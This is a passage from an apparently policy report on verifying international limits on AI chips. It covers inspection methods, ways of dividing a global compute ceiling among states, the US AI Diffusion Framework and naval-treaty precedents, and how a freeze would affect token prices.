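For reasons like these, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres. Inspectors could keep a ledger of all the chips ever made and subtract those they had counted or seen destroyed, which would leave the number missing. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Inspectors could learn from the ledger that a million H100-equivalents were missing without finding any hidden buildings.

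But a global ledger cannot show which state has the missing chips, and a national ceiling depends on knowing that. Inspectors would need shipping records, company accounts, intelligence or whistleblowers to attribute the chips to a state. Otherwise the treaty body would have to leave them out of every state's total or accuse a state on weak evidence.

The search for hidden chips should get easier after the treaty's first years. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track all new chips, none of these can reach hidden sites, so inspectors would only have to find chips sold before the treaty. Those would gradually wear out.

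### How much error a ceiling can tolerate

Suppose a state with a ceiling of 10 million H100-equivalents declares exactly that many and hides another 200,000, or 2%. If the treaty is meant to limit how much AI the whole economy can run, this violation is trivial, because the state can run only 2% more inference than it should.

If the treaty is meant to prevent a single dangerous project, 200,000 chips is a large number. It is about a third of SpaceXAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, and a secret project would not need to use any of them to serve customers. In one cluster, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in 72 days.

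To find the acceptable error, negotiators would divide the largest hidden stock they could tolerate by the ceiling. With 40,000 H100s, the same run would take about a year. If they were willing to tolerate that many, inspectors would need this accuracy:

| National ceiling | Largest acceptable undeclared share |
|---|---|
| 500,000 H100-equivalents | 8% |
| 2 million | 2% |
| 10 million | 0.4% |
| 50 million | 0.08% |

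Current estimates are far less accurate than the bottom two rows. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom, and at its central estimate a third of China's capacity would have gone unrecorded. Inspectors with access to factories and data centres should do much better, but nobody has tested how much. A low ceiling allows them a larger percentage error, but it also gives a state more reason to cheat, because each hidden chip adds proportionally more to its capacity.

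### Telling inference from training

Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing if a treaty limits only inference, restricts some data centres to inference, or sets rules for particular models. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya expects that totals such as the split between training and inference will not be enough to prevent covert AI development, and wants evidence that identifies each piece of work. Unlike company auditors, inspectors may not be able to start from the operator's own logs, because the operator may be a rival government that wants to deceive them.

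The least intrusive check measures a chip's electricity supply. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while it was idle, did inference or trained a small model. A detection program learned the patterns of the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds.

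The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate a million separately monitored chips would produce more than 110,000 false alarms an hour. The method depends on a good reference recording. A recording that omits some permitted work causes constant alarms, which alert inspectors to the problem, but a corrupted recording can make the monitor miss training without any sign of failure. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights and ran on a single chip, so the method remains untested on frontier models running on thousands of chips.

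Inspectors could get stronger evidence by re-running some of the work. Cankaya's version has five steps:

1. Devices on the data centre's cables record what goes in and out. They give the inspectors only a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record.
2. The operator keeps the full record and declares which model produced each output from which input.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the outputs at random.
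4. The operator enters the records for those outputs into an isolated computer, which runs the inputs again on a frozen copy of the declared model.
5. The computer reports whether the results match, and reveals nothing else beyond what both sides have agreed to disclose.

Rerunning a frozen model on the same prompts can reproduce its answers, but not the output of a model whose weights have changed or the updates that chips exchange during training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same principle to all traffic in and out of a data centre. The operator has to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic the inspectors have hashed.

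Small rounding differences used to complicate the comparison, because the same model could give slightly different results on two runs and a cheating operator could blame a mismatch on chance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact matches across several generations of Nvidia chips as long as the operator records a few key conditions of the original run, so the comparison becomes pass or fail.

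Inspectors can re-run a small sample because large-scale cheating leaves many false outputs. If a fraction *f* of the outputs is false and they check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If one output in a thousand is false, a sample of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance of including one. If only one in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.5%. Whether that matters depends on how much a state could achieve with so few violations.

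A mismatch could still come from a software bug or a hardware fault. Cankaya warns that the agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every error as a violation, but that ignoring errors would let cheats pass off violations as mistakes. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. Nobody has built the system yet, but Cankaya's design goal is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

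Some operators would object to running their models and customers' prompts on a computer that the other side had helped to design. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test that would not reveal confidential information, including the model and the data. Roughly, inference can be divided into small pieces that a computer can reproduce separately, and the paper argues that frontier training cannot. Inspectors would check whether the work being run can be divided in this way.

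Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work took place, and the chips might have done other work as well. Power readings can help set an upper bound on that other work, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that they leave a margin of uncertainty when used alone. Inspectors could narrow that margin by re-running the declared work on their own hardware and measuring the energy it takes.

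### Limits on data and memory

The bandwidth limits that Kokotajlo suggested for inference data centres would hamper training no matter what software the operator used. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that a cable's maximum data rate still applies if someone breaks the security rules. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else.

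A GB200 rack that writes 400,000 tokens per second sends out less than 2 megabytes of text per second, so a limit of 10 megabytes per second would be more than enough for its output. But racks that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, a full set of updates is a terabyte and would take 28 hours to send at that limit. In ordinary training, chips exchange such updates at every step, often several times a minute.

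The limit would also restrict services that produce video, which needs much more data than text. Researchers are developing training methods that require less communication, which could make the slowdown much smaller than the 28 hours suggests. Nobody knows how well these methods would work for a frontier model under such a tight limit.

Inspectors could also have the operator wipe the chips' memory regularly, which would erase any training progress stored there. To verify the wipe, the inspectors would send a starting number from which the machine calculates enough data to fill its memory. They would then ask for the contents of random locations and allow too little time to recalculate them. A machine that answers correctly must have stored the data, so it has no space for anything else. The operator would then reload the approved model.

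The engineering firm Amodo Design has tested memory wipes on H200s, as samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. Scaled up to a GB200 compute tray, the results suggest that filling the processors' memory would take about 43 minutes. Doing this daily would use up 3% of the chips' working time. Wiping the disks as well would bring the total to about 24 hours, so a daily wipe would leave no time for work. The test disk was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes per second, but over a full terabyte it averaged about 160 mebibytes (roughly 170 megabytes) per second.

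Amodo Design plans to study wiping several disks in parallel, as well as data centres that keep storage separate from the chips. It expects that less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) would have to remain unwiped. The 43 minutes exclude the time needed to check the answers. Network switches and other devices also have memory.

### What existing hardware allows

The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its location and its split between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. More detailed studies suggest that methods for verifying the amount and location are much closer to ready than methods for verifying the split.

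Scher and Thiergart concluded that governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. Most of the technical methods they examined still needed years of research, but physical access could often make up for missing technology. They considered limits on data links especially promising because these would require only minor changes to existing equipment. They also thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

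Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Their study covers the use of thousands of chips over several months, so it doesn't promise to catch smaller projects. Together with Scher and Thiergart's findings, it gives this picture:

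| Method | Does it work with existing chips? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Yes | States have to admit foreign inspectors |
| Limits on data links | Yes, with minor changes to equipment | Training methods may come to need less communication |
| Devices that record network traffic | Yes, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips | Technical, logistical and security problems |
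| Power meters and other sensors | Yes | Analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Security features inside chips | Only if the chips are secure enough | States may not trust the suppliers |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | They need no special chips | Results depend on people's loyalty and ability to keep secrets |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research has made substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also finds workable approaches and argues that early investment would reduce their cost and the security concerns they raise. Some rules, especially detailed ones about AI in mobile devices such as weapons, would remain hard to verify for both political and technical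 reasons.

A technology's readiness also depends on who might try to cheat the inspectors. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates secure hardware that certifies which model produced an answer as "near-term". A regulator could require it within two or three years, because the components are already in commercial use. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government, and Cankaya's design does not rely on such certificates alone.

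Some of the equipment for monitored inference sites may be built for other reasons. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that protect a government's models from foreign spies, with strict internal partitions and links that carry data in only one direction. RAND says operators can build them today with proven technology. Inspectors would still need additional access to confirm that the chips inside were doing only inference.

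## Dividing a global ceiling among states

Inspectors can find a state in breach only if governments have already agreed how many chips it may have. Governments could negotiate each country's ceiling separately, or fix a total for the world and divide it by a rule. No AI agreement has done either. The closest precedents are a US export rule from 2025, which set chip quotas for most countries without their consent, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers agreed on the relative sizes of their fleets.

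### Who has the chips now

Because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan, customs records show roughly where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses such records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of new capacity at 78% in the first half of 2026.

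China's share depends heavily on the measure, because Chinese companies rely more on slower chips. If a treaty divided 20 million H100-equivalents according to present holdings, China's quota could vary more than threefold:

| Measure of China's holdings | Share of world total | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| Known holdings of Chinese companies, by computing power | 5.5% | 1.1 million |
| Trade and production data, by computing power | 10% | 2.0 million |
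| Electric power | 11% | 2.2 million |
| Number of chips | 18% | 3.6 million |

The first row is low partly because it leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, both omissions noted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The electric-power figure comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which also draws on Epoch AI's ownership data. A chart in the bank MUFG's newsletter, *The AI Weekly* (2026), gives China 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because so little about them is public. A larger declared stock would earn China a larger quota, so it would have an unusual reason to reveal hidden chips before a treaty took effect.

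Europe has much less. MUFG puts the European Union's share below 5%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

### One total, seven divisions

Suppose governments fix the world total at 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. (Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower world total of 17.1 million.) The table shows what each party would get, in millions:

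| Rule | United States | China | EU | India | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 14.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Population | 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| Economic output | 5.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| US–China parity | 8.2 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| US–China ratio of 9 to 1 | 14.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| US–China ratio of 5 to 3 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
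| Tradable permits, before trading | 7.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 6.7 |

The numbers are illustrative and rounded. The first row uses Epoch AI's shares for the United States and China, 5% for the EU and an assumed 1% for India. Economic output is at market exchange rates. The parity and ratio rows keep everyone else's holdings unchanged and divide the 16.4 million that the two leading powers now have. The permits row allocates half the total by present holdings and half by population.

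**Present holdings.** This rule would be the easiest to start, since nobody would have to switch anything off. But it would freeze the American lead, which China is likely to refuse. India would have room for 200,000 H100-equivalents, although Europe 2031 lists three announced Indian projects that total 5 gigawatts. At 670 watts per H100-equivalent, the average for today's world stock, those projects could hold about 7.5 million. Some American allies would do even worse, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues know of no major AI chip concentrations operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

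The rule would also reward states for buying chips during the talks. Negotiators could prevent this by basing each state's share on its holdings at a past date, but a country whose first large data centre opened after that date would then have to close it.

If the ceiling were divided by population, India and China would gain most among the four, and the United States would have to shut down about 94% of its chips. No American government would agree to those terms, and small countries that host large data centres would object too. The United Arab Emirates has announced a 5-gigawatt project, but its 11 million people would entitle it to about 27,000 H100-equivalents. Many poorer countries could not afford to fill their quotas, so the world's actual capacity would fall far below the ceiling of 20 million until they could.

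**Economic output.** The EU would do best under this rule, with more than three times its present capacity, while the United States would lose almost two-thirds of its own. Governments would argue about how to measure output. If it were adjusted for differences in prices, China's economy would be larger than the American one, so China would get about 4 million chips and the United States about 3 million, while India's quota would rise from 0.7 to 1.7 million. If AI made rich economies grow faster, regular updates to the quotas would give the countries with the most AI a growing share of the chips.

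Under parity with the United States, China would need another 6.2 million H100-equivalents to reach its quota, and it could not make them soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. The United States would have to switch off 6.2 million H100-equivalents and then let its companies sell China a similar number. The treaty could instead cap both countries at China's present level of 2 million each, but the United States would then lose 86% of its capacity. India and the EU would probably object to any treaty that reserved four-fifths of the world's AI compute for two countries.

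Parity alone would not make the deal stable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic study of restraint between two countries, finds that mutual restraint can benefit both, while a country that holds back alone is exposed. But even between equally capable countries, an agreement lasts only as long as each still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. Under a 50–50 split, neither side would have that time if a breakout took two weeks and a response took a month.

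**Permits.** Each state receives permits and may sell those it doesn't need. In the example, the United States would start 6.8 million permits short. Since the world total equals the present stock of chips, it would have to buy every spare permit in the world, including 700,000 from China, to keep all its chips running. At a yearly price of $1,000 per permit, this would cost the United States $6.8 billion, about 1% of what the largest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. India could earn $1.7 billion from its spare permits. Scarcity might push the price much higher.

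Trading would make a population-based quota more acceptable to rich states, because they could buy permits to keep their chips. But it is poorly suited to a treaty against breakout, because a million AI chips are more dangerous added to the largest fleet than spread across fifty small ones. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a climate treaty can let countries trade allowances. Members of an AI treaty could limit how many permits one state may hold after trading, but they would then have to negotiate a second set of ceilings.

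### Managing a ratio through exports

The ratio rules have a source in current American politics, in a proposal about exports rather than a treaty. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) argues that Washington should manage the ratio between the two countries' total compute instead of only trying to keep China's chips a generation behind. It puts the present ratio at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in America's favour, and would aim for 8 or 9 to 1. The United States would sell China chips no better than the best ones China makes in commercial quantities, and would limit the number sold to hold the ratio.

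John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter rule under which the United States would approve sales only while it had at least ten times China's total data-centre compute.

The government's own January 2026 rule is looser, allowing Chinese customers to buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. AI Frontiers calculates that this could lead to as many as 2 million sales. That many would double China's estimated 2 million H100-equivalents.

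To set a ratio, states must agree on an estimate of both totals. Epoch AI's shares give 7.2 to 1, below the whole range in AI Frontiers. On that estimate, Moolenaar's rule would already forbid all sales, and a treaty that fixed the ratio at 9 to 1 would force China to give up a fifth of its chips. The inputs to such estimates are just as uncertain. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis said about 800,000. AI Frontiers also warns against updating the estimate only once a year, because one mistake would affect a whole year's orders, and the chips would stay in use long after the mistake was corrected.

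Inspectors inside China could settle much of this, which favors negotiating a ratio over enforcing one through export controls. But China has little reason to admit inspectors under a ratio that lets the United States keep nine times its capacity.

### A quota that one country imposed

The United States has already tried to give most of the world's countries a compute quota. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes three groups of countries:

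| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18 close partners, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Tier 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE | A quota for each country |
| Tier 3 | Countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Presumption of refusal |

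Each Tier 2 country could import chips with a combined 790 million TPP, equal to 49,901 H100s, through the end of 2027. A country that used up this quota in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that a government could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States.

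Companies had several ways around the country limit:

- Any company in Tier 2 could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the quota. Carnegie Endowment points out that someone could set up several shell companies to collect more. Thirty of them could have matched a country's entire three-year quota in one year.
- A Tier 2 company that met strict security requirements could apply to install about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027.
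- A large American cloud company could get a general authorisation to build abroad. It had to keep at least half its AI compute in the United States and three-quarters in Tier 1 countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

The officials who designed the rule expected that more computing power would soon bring major advances in AI. They wanted to keep the largest clusters and the most powerful models in the United States and a few allied countries, while letting most ordinary trade continue. They also wanted to make smuggling to China harder and to gain leverage over other governments, which could get more chips by adopting American security standards. The concern about smuggling had some basis, since Epoch AI later found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

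A fixed quota of this kind becomes a smaller share of global capacity as the world builds more chips. CSIS shows that 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 GB300s. A country that bought newer chips under the quota would keep the same arithmetic capacity but fall behind everyone without a quota. Stanford HAI reports that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A quota equal to 0.29% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would fall to less than 0.03% of the global total after two more years of such growth.

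Oracle was among the most vocal corporate critics. Its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have put the company over the 7% limit, and one of its executives published a series of posts against the rule. Malaysia had the most to lose. It had about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023, and SemiAnalysis projected 3.5 gigawatts by 2027.

India and Israel complained about being placed in the middle group. Poland and the Baltic states were in the same group as Yemen, although they are NATO members and strong supporters of American security policy. CSIS thought these countries would resent being told that they may not try to lead in AI far more than being told that they were never going to. It expected some of them to build AI systems that did not depend on the United States, perhaps using open Chinese models.

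The quota would have let the UAE and some other countries in the Gulf and Central Asia buy some advanced chips without a licence, when previously they had needed one for every chip. The Carnegie Endowment wanted to keep the tiers but admit Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU to the top tier, raise India's quota and drop the 7% limit.

Instead, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

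The framework shows that officials can write a national compute quota in precise units and attach it to a supply chain. It provides little evidence about whether states would accept one, since none of the countries with quotas had agreed to them and the United States set no limit for itself. The quotas covered only imports of controlled chips, so chips that a country made itself or bought from Huawei would not have counted. A new president could cancel the system in four months because there were no treaty partners to consult.

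### The ratio that Japan accepted

The five powers at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 agreed to national limits on warship tonnage. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. The powers set similar limits for aircraft carriers and, with a few exceptions, stopped building new capital ships for ten years. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

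At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921, the country with the strongest building programme gave up the most. The United States was on course to have the world's most powerful fleet, but Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, half of them unfinished. Congress had little wish to pay for the programme, so the United States might never have gained the lead he was giving up.

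Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage, the minimum its planners thought they needed to defend the western Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew it would settle for 60%. Japan accepted that figure in return for keeping the new battleship *Mutsu* and a promise that the United States and Britain would build no new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, agreed because he believed Japan could not win a building race against the American economy, but his chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji, thought the ratio was humiliating.

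That disagreement split the Japanese navy for the next decade. The competition also moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number each country could have. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Japanese government accepted it over the naval staff's objections, and later that year a nationalist shot the prime minister, who died of his wounds in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, then demanded equal limits. The treaty expired at the end of 1936.

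A ratio can therefore last for years when the weaker side expects to do worse without it and receives something in return. The Japanese government's reasons for signing weakened as the country rearmed, while the navy grew more resentful of its permanently lower rank. Negotiators on AI chips could try to avoid this by letting the ratio change on a schedule, as Plan A does, but Plan A relies on a growing total. Under a fixed total of 20 million H100-equivalents, each percentage point added to China's share would leave 200,000 fewer for other states.

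### What the United States and China might accept

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not sign an agreement to slow AI development if it would be permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring China to a deal that restrains both countries. Applied to chips, this could mean tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment if China refused, and relaxing them if it agreed to limits on both countries. The aim would be to leave China worse off without a deal than with one, much as Katō Tomosaburō judged Japan to be in 1922.

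The United States has the means to make that threat. Huawei's output is low, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. But China has shown some willingness to go without American chips. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Those chips would increase China's estimated computing power by 30%. A government that leaves so many chips in storage may not concede much for permission to buy more.

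Throttling also conflicts with the current policy of selling H200s to China. Each chip sold leaves China better off if no deal is reached, which weakens the threat, though the sales also give the United States something it could later withhold.

Others doubt that China would keep to a deal even if it signed one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* judges that the Chinese government has little willingness to make and honour firm commitments on AI safety. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was more hopeful and urged the two governments to use their September talks to discuss slowing AI development, starting with a shared definition of urgent safety concerns.

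Those talks have produced a channel for discussion but no known limits on compute. Fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' meeting, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after the September summit the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) says Trump spoke afterwards of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

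No division in the table is an obvious compromise. China would probably reject 9 to 1, and 5 to 3 would require the United States to give up about 4 million H100-equivalents while China tripled its stock. An early agreement is more likely to limit additions than existing chips. If both countries agreed to add the same number each year, for example, neither would have to switch off any chips, and the ratio would slowly narrow. At a million a year each, it would fall from 7.2 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1 in five years. However, the world total would rise every year, so this would limit growth without fixing a ceiling.

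### Counting rented capacity

A quota also has to cover chips that companies rent abroad, since many large systems are available remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes. CSIS cites projections that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, will be leasing 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If all of it ran AI chips at 670 watts per H100-equivalent, it would power about 940,000 of them, nearly half of China's estimated total. The real number would be smaller, because cooling and ordinary servers would use some of the power.

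If those chips counted against Malaysia's quota, they would far exceed its share under a population rule, which is less than 90,000. Malaysia would have to evict its largest tenant, and China would gain the loophole that any territorial rule creates. A US rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies addresses the same loophole through export controls.

Rented chips should count against the quota of the state where the tenant's parent company is based. The Diffusion Framework already depended on where a company's ultimate parent was based, so a Chinese firm could not have avoided the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Where a cloud company sells computing time to many small customers, the chips should count against the cloud company's home state, because that company decides who may use them and because this would avoid double counting.

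A host government could still seize the chips. A separate limit on how many chips each country may host could address that danger. These hosting limits would not have to add up to the global total, so Malaysia might have a quota of 90,000 chips for its own companies and permission to host a million. States that feared a seizure could ask for lower hosting limits in countries they did not trust.

The treaty body should count a tenant's peak capacity in each quarter, not its capacity on the last day. Otherwise a state could rent a large fleet for a few weeks, complete a training run and return the chips before the count.

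## Commercial demand and the stability of a fixed ceiling

A ceiling that suits every government when they sign a treaty may be far too low for their economies two years later. Demand for AI appears to be growing faster than companies can build data centres, and a fixed ceiling would widen the gap every year. Companies and their customers would press governments to raise the ceiling, overlook breaches or leave the treaty.

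### How fast demand is growing

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is much less reliable than the supply figure because nobody publishes a world total. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated about 5 billion per second for all providers. Both totals had been growing roughly tenfold a year.

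Epoch AI also estimated demand by extrapolating from the heaviest users. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it that heavily, total demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate only about 500 million per second with very long prompts, so they would struggle to meet the top of that range.

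These proxies may overstate how fast demand would grow at a constant price. Many providers cut their prices over the period, which encouraged more use. The totals also count a token from a small, cheap model the same as one from a frontier model. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain but still thinks demand is probably outgrowing supply.

Developers' spending has grown very fast, though more slowly than their token counts. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record investment by the largest cloud companies would not buy enough compute to meet all the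 demand.

Epoch AI cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to real US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. The net contribution was smaller because much of the equipment was imported, and GDP excludes imports. A country that agreed to stop building data centres would still lose a noticeable share of its growth in the first year.

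One large AI service has already run short of chips. Users of the free app and website run by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, began to report new restrictions on 15 November 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that some reached a daily limit after less than two hours. DeepSeek also cut the longest permitted input to about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting long conversations left inactive for a week, or for as little as three days according to some users.

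*调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that developers used 59.2 trillion tokens of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in one week of November through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, up from 15.8 trillion a week two months earlier. The model had only come out in September, so some of that increase came from customers switching from other models. DeepSeek did not apply the new restrictions to developers who pay by the token. Its free users lost access first, and many complained that they would gladly have paid but had no subscription to buy.

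### What a freeze would do to prices

A simple model shows how quickly a ceiling could raise prices. Let *D* be the growth in demand at a constant price, *K* the growth in the number of chips and *E* the growth in the number of tokens each chip can produce. The price of a token then changes by a factor of

*P* = (*D* ÷ (*K* × *E*))<sup>1/*ε*</sup>

where *ε* is the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of one means that a 1% rise in price reduces the number of tokens people buy by about 1%. A higher value means that they cut back more.

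Suppose a treaty freezes the number of chips, so *K* is 1. Demand grows tenfold in a year and better software triples the output of each chip, roughly the gain that Nebius and doubleAI each achieved on one model. With an elasticity of one, the price rises by a factor of 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3.

| Elasticity of demand | Token price after one year | Revenue per chip after one year | Token price after two years |
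|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 times higher | 33 times higher | 123 times higher |
| 1 | 3.3 times | 10 times | 11 times |
| 1.1 | 3.0 times | 9 times | 9 times |
| 2 | 1.8 times | 5.5 times | 3.3 times |

Without a treaty, the number of chips might grow 3.4-fold as well. The price would then barely change, because 3.4 × 3 is slightly more than 10, so in this model the ceiling causes the entire price increase.

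The best available estimate puts the short-run price elasticity of demand "just above one" (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). It comes from comparing sellers of the same open models, so it includes customers who moved to a cheaper seller. Under a ceiling, every seller would be short of chips and customers could not avoid the price increase by switching, so total demand is probably less elastic than that. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes demand as inelastic overall. Over several years, businesses could redesign their products to use fewer tokens, which would make demand more elastic.

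Demand cannot grow tenfold a year for long at a constant price. If customers pay $15,000 a year for each of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, they spend $300 billion a year. Three years of tenfold growth would raise this to $300 trillion, more than twice the output of the world economy. Growth has to slow well before then, but a frozen ceiling would first have to stay in place through a year or two of very steep price rises.

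### Who gains and who pays

When a limit on supply pushes the price of something above its cost, economists call the extra income a scarcity rent. Suppose buying and running an H100-equivalent costs $15,000 a year. With an elasticity of one, the same chip earns $150,000 a year after capacity has been frozen for a year, and $135,000 of that is scarcity rent.

If governments gave the permits free to whoever already had chips, most of the rent would go to a few cloud companies. Five of them owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. AI developers that lease chips from these companies would pay more when they renewed their contracts, and would pass on what they could of the increase to customers. If governments auctioned the permits each year, the rent would go to the public instead, and finance ministries would have a reason to defend the ceiling.

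Under the tradable scheme, the United States would have to buy the 6.8 million permits it lacked from other states. At $135,000 each, they would cost about $920 billion a year, compared with $6.8 billion at the earlier price of $1,000. Congress would be unlikely to send that much abroad every year for the right to switch on chips that American companies already own.

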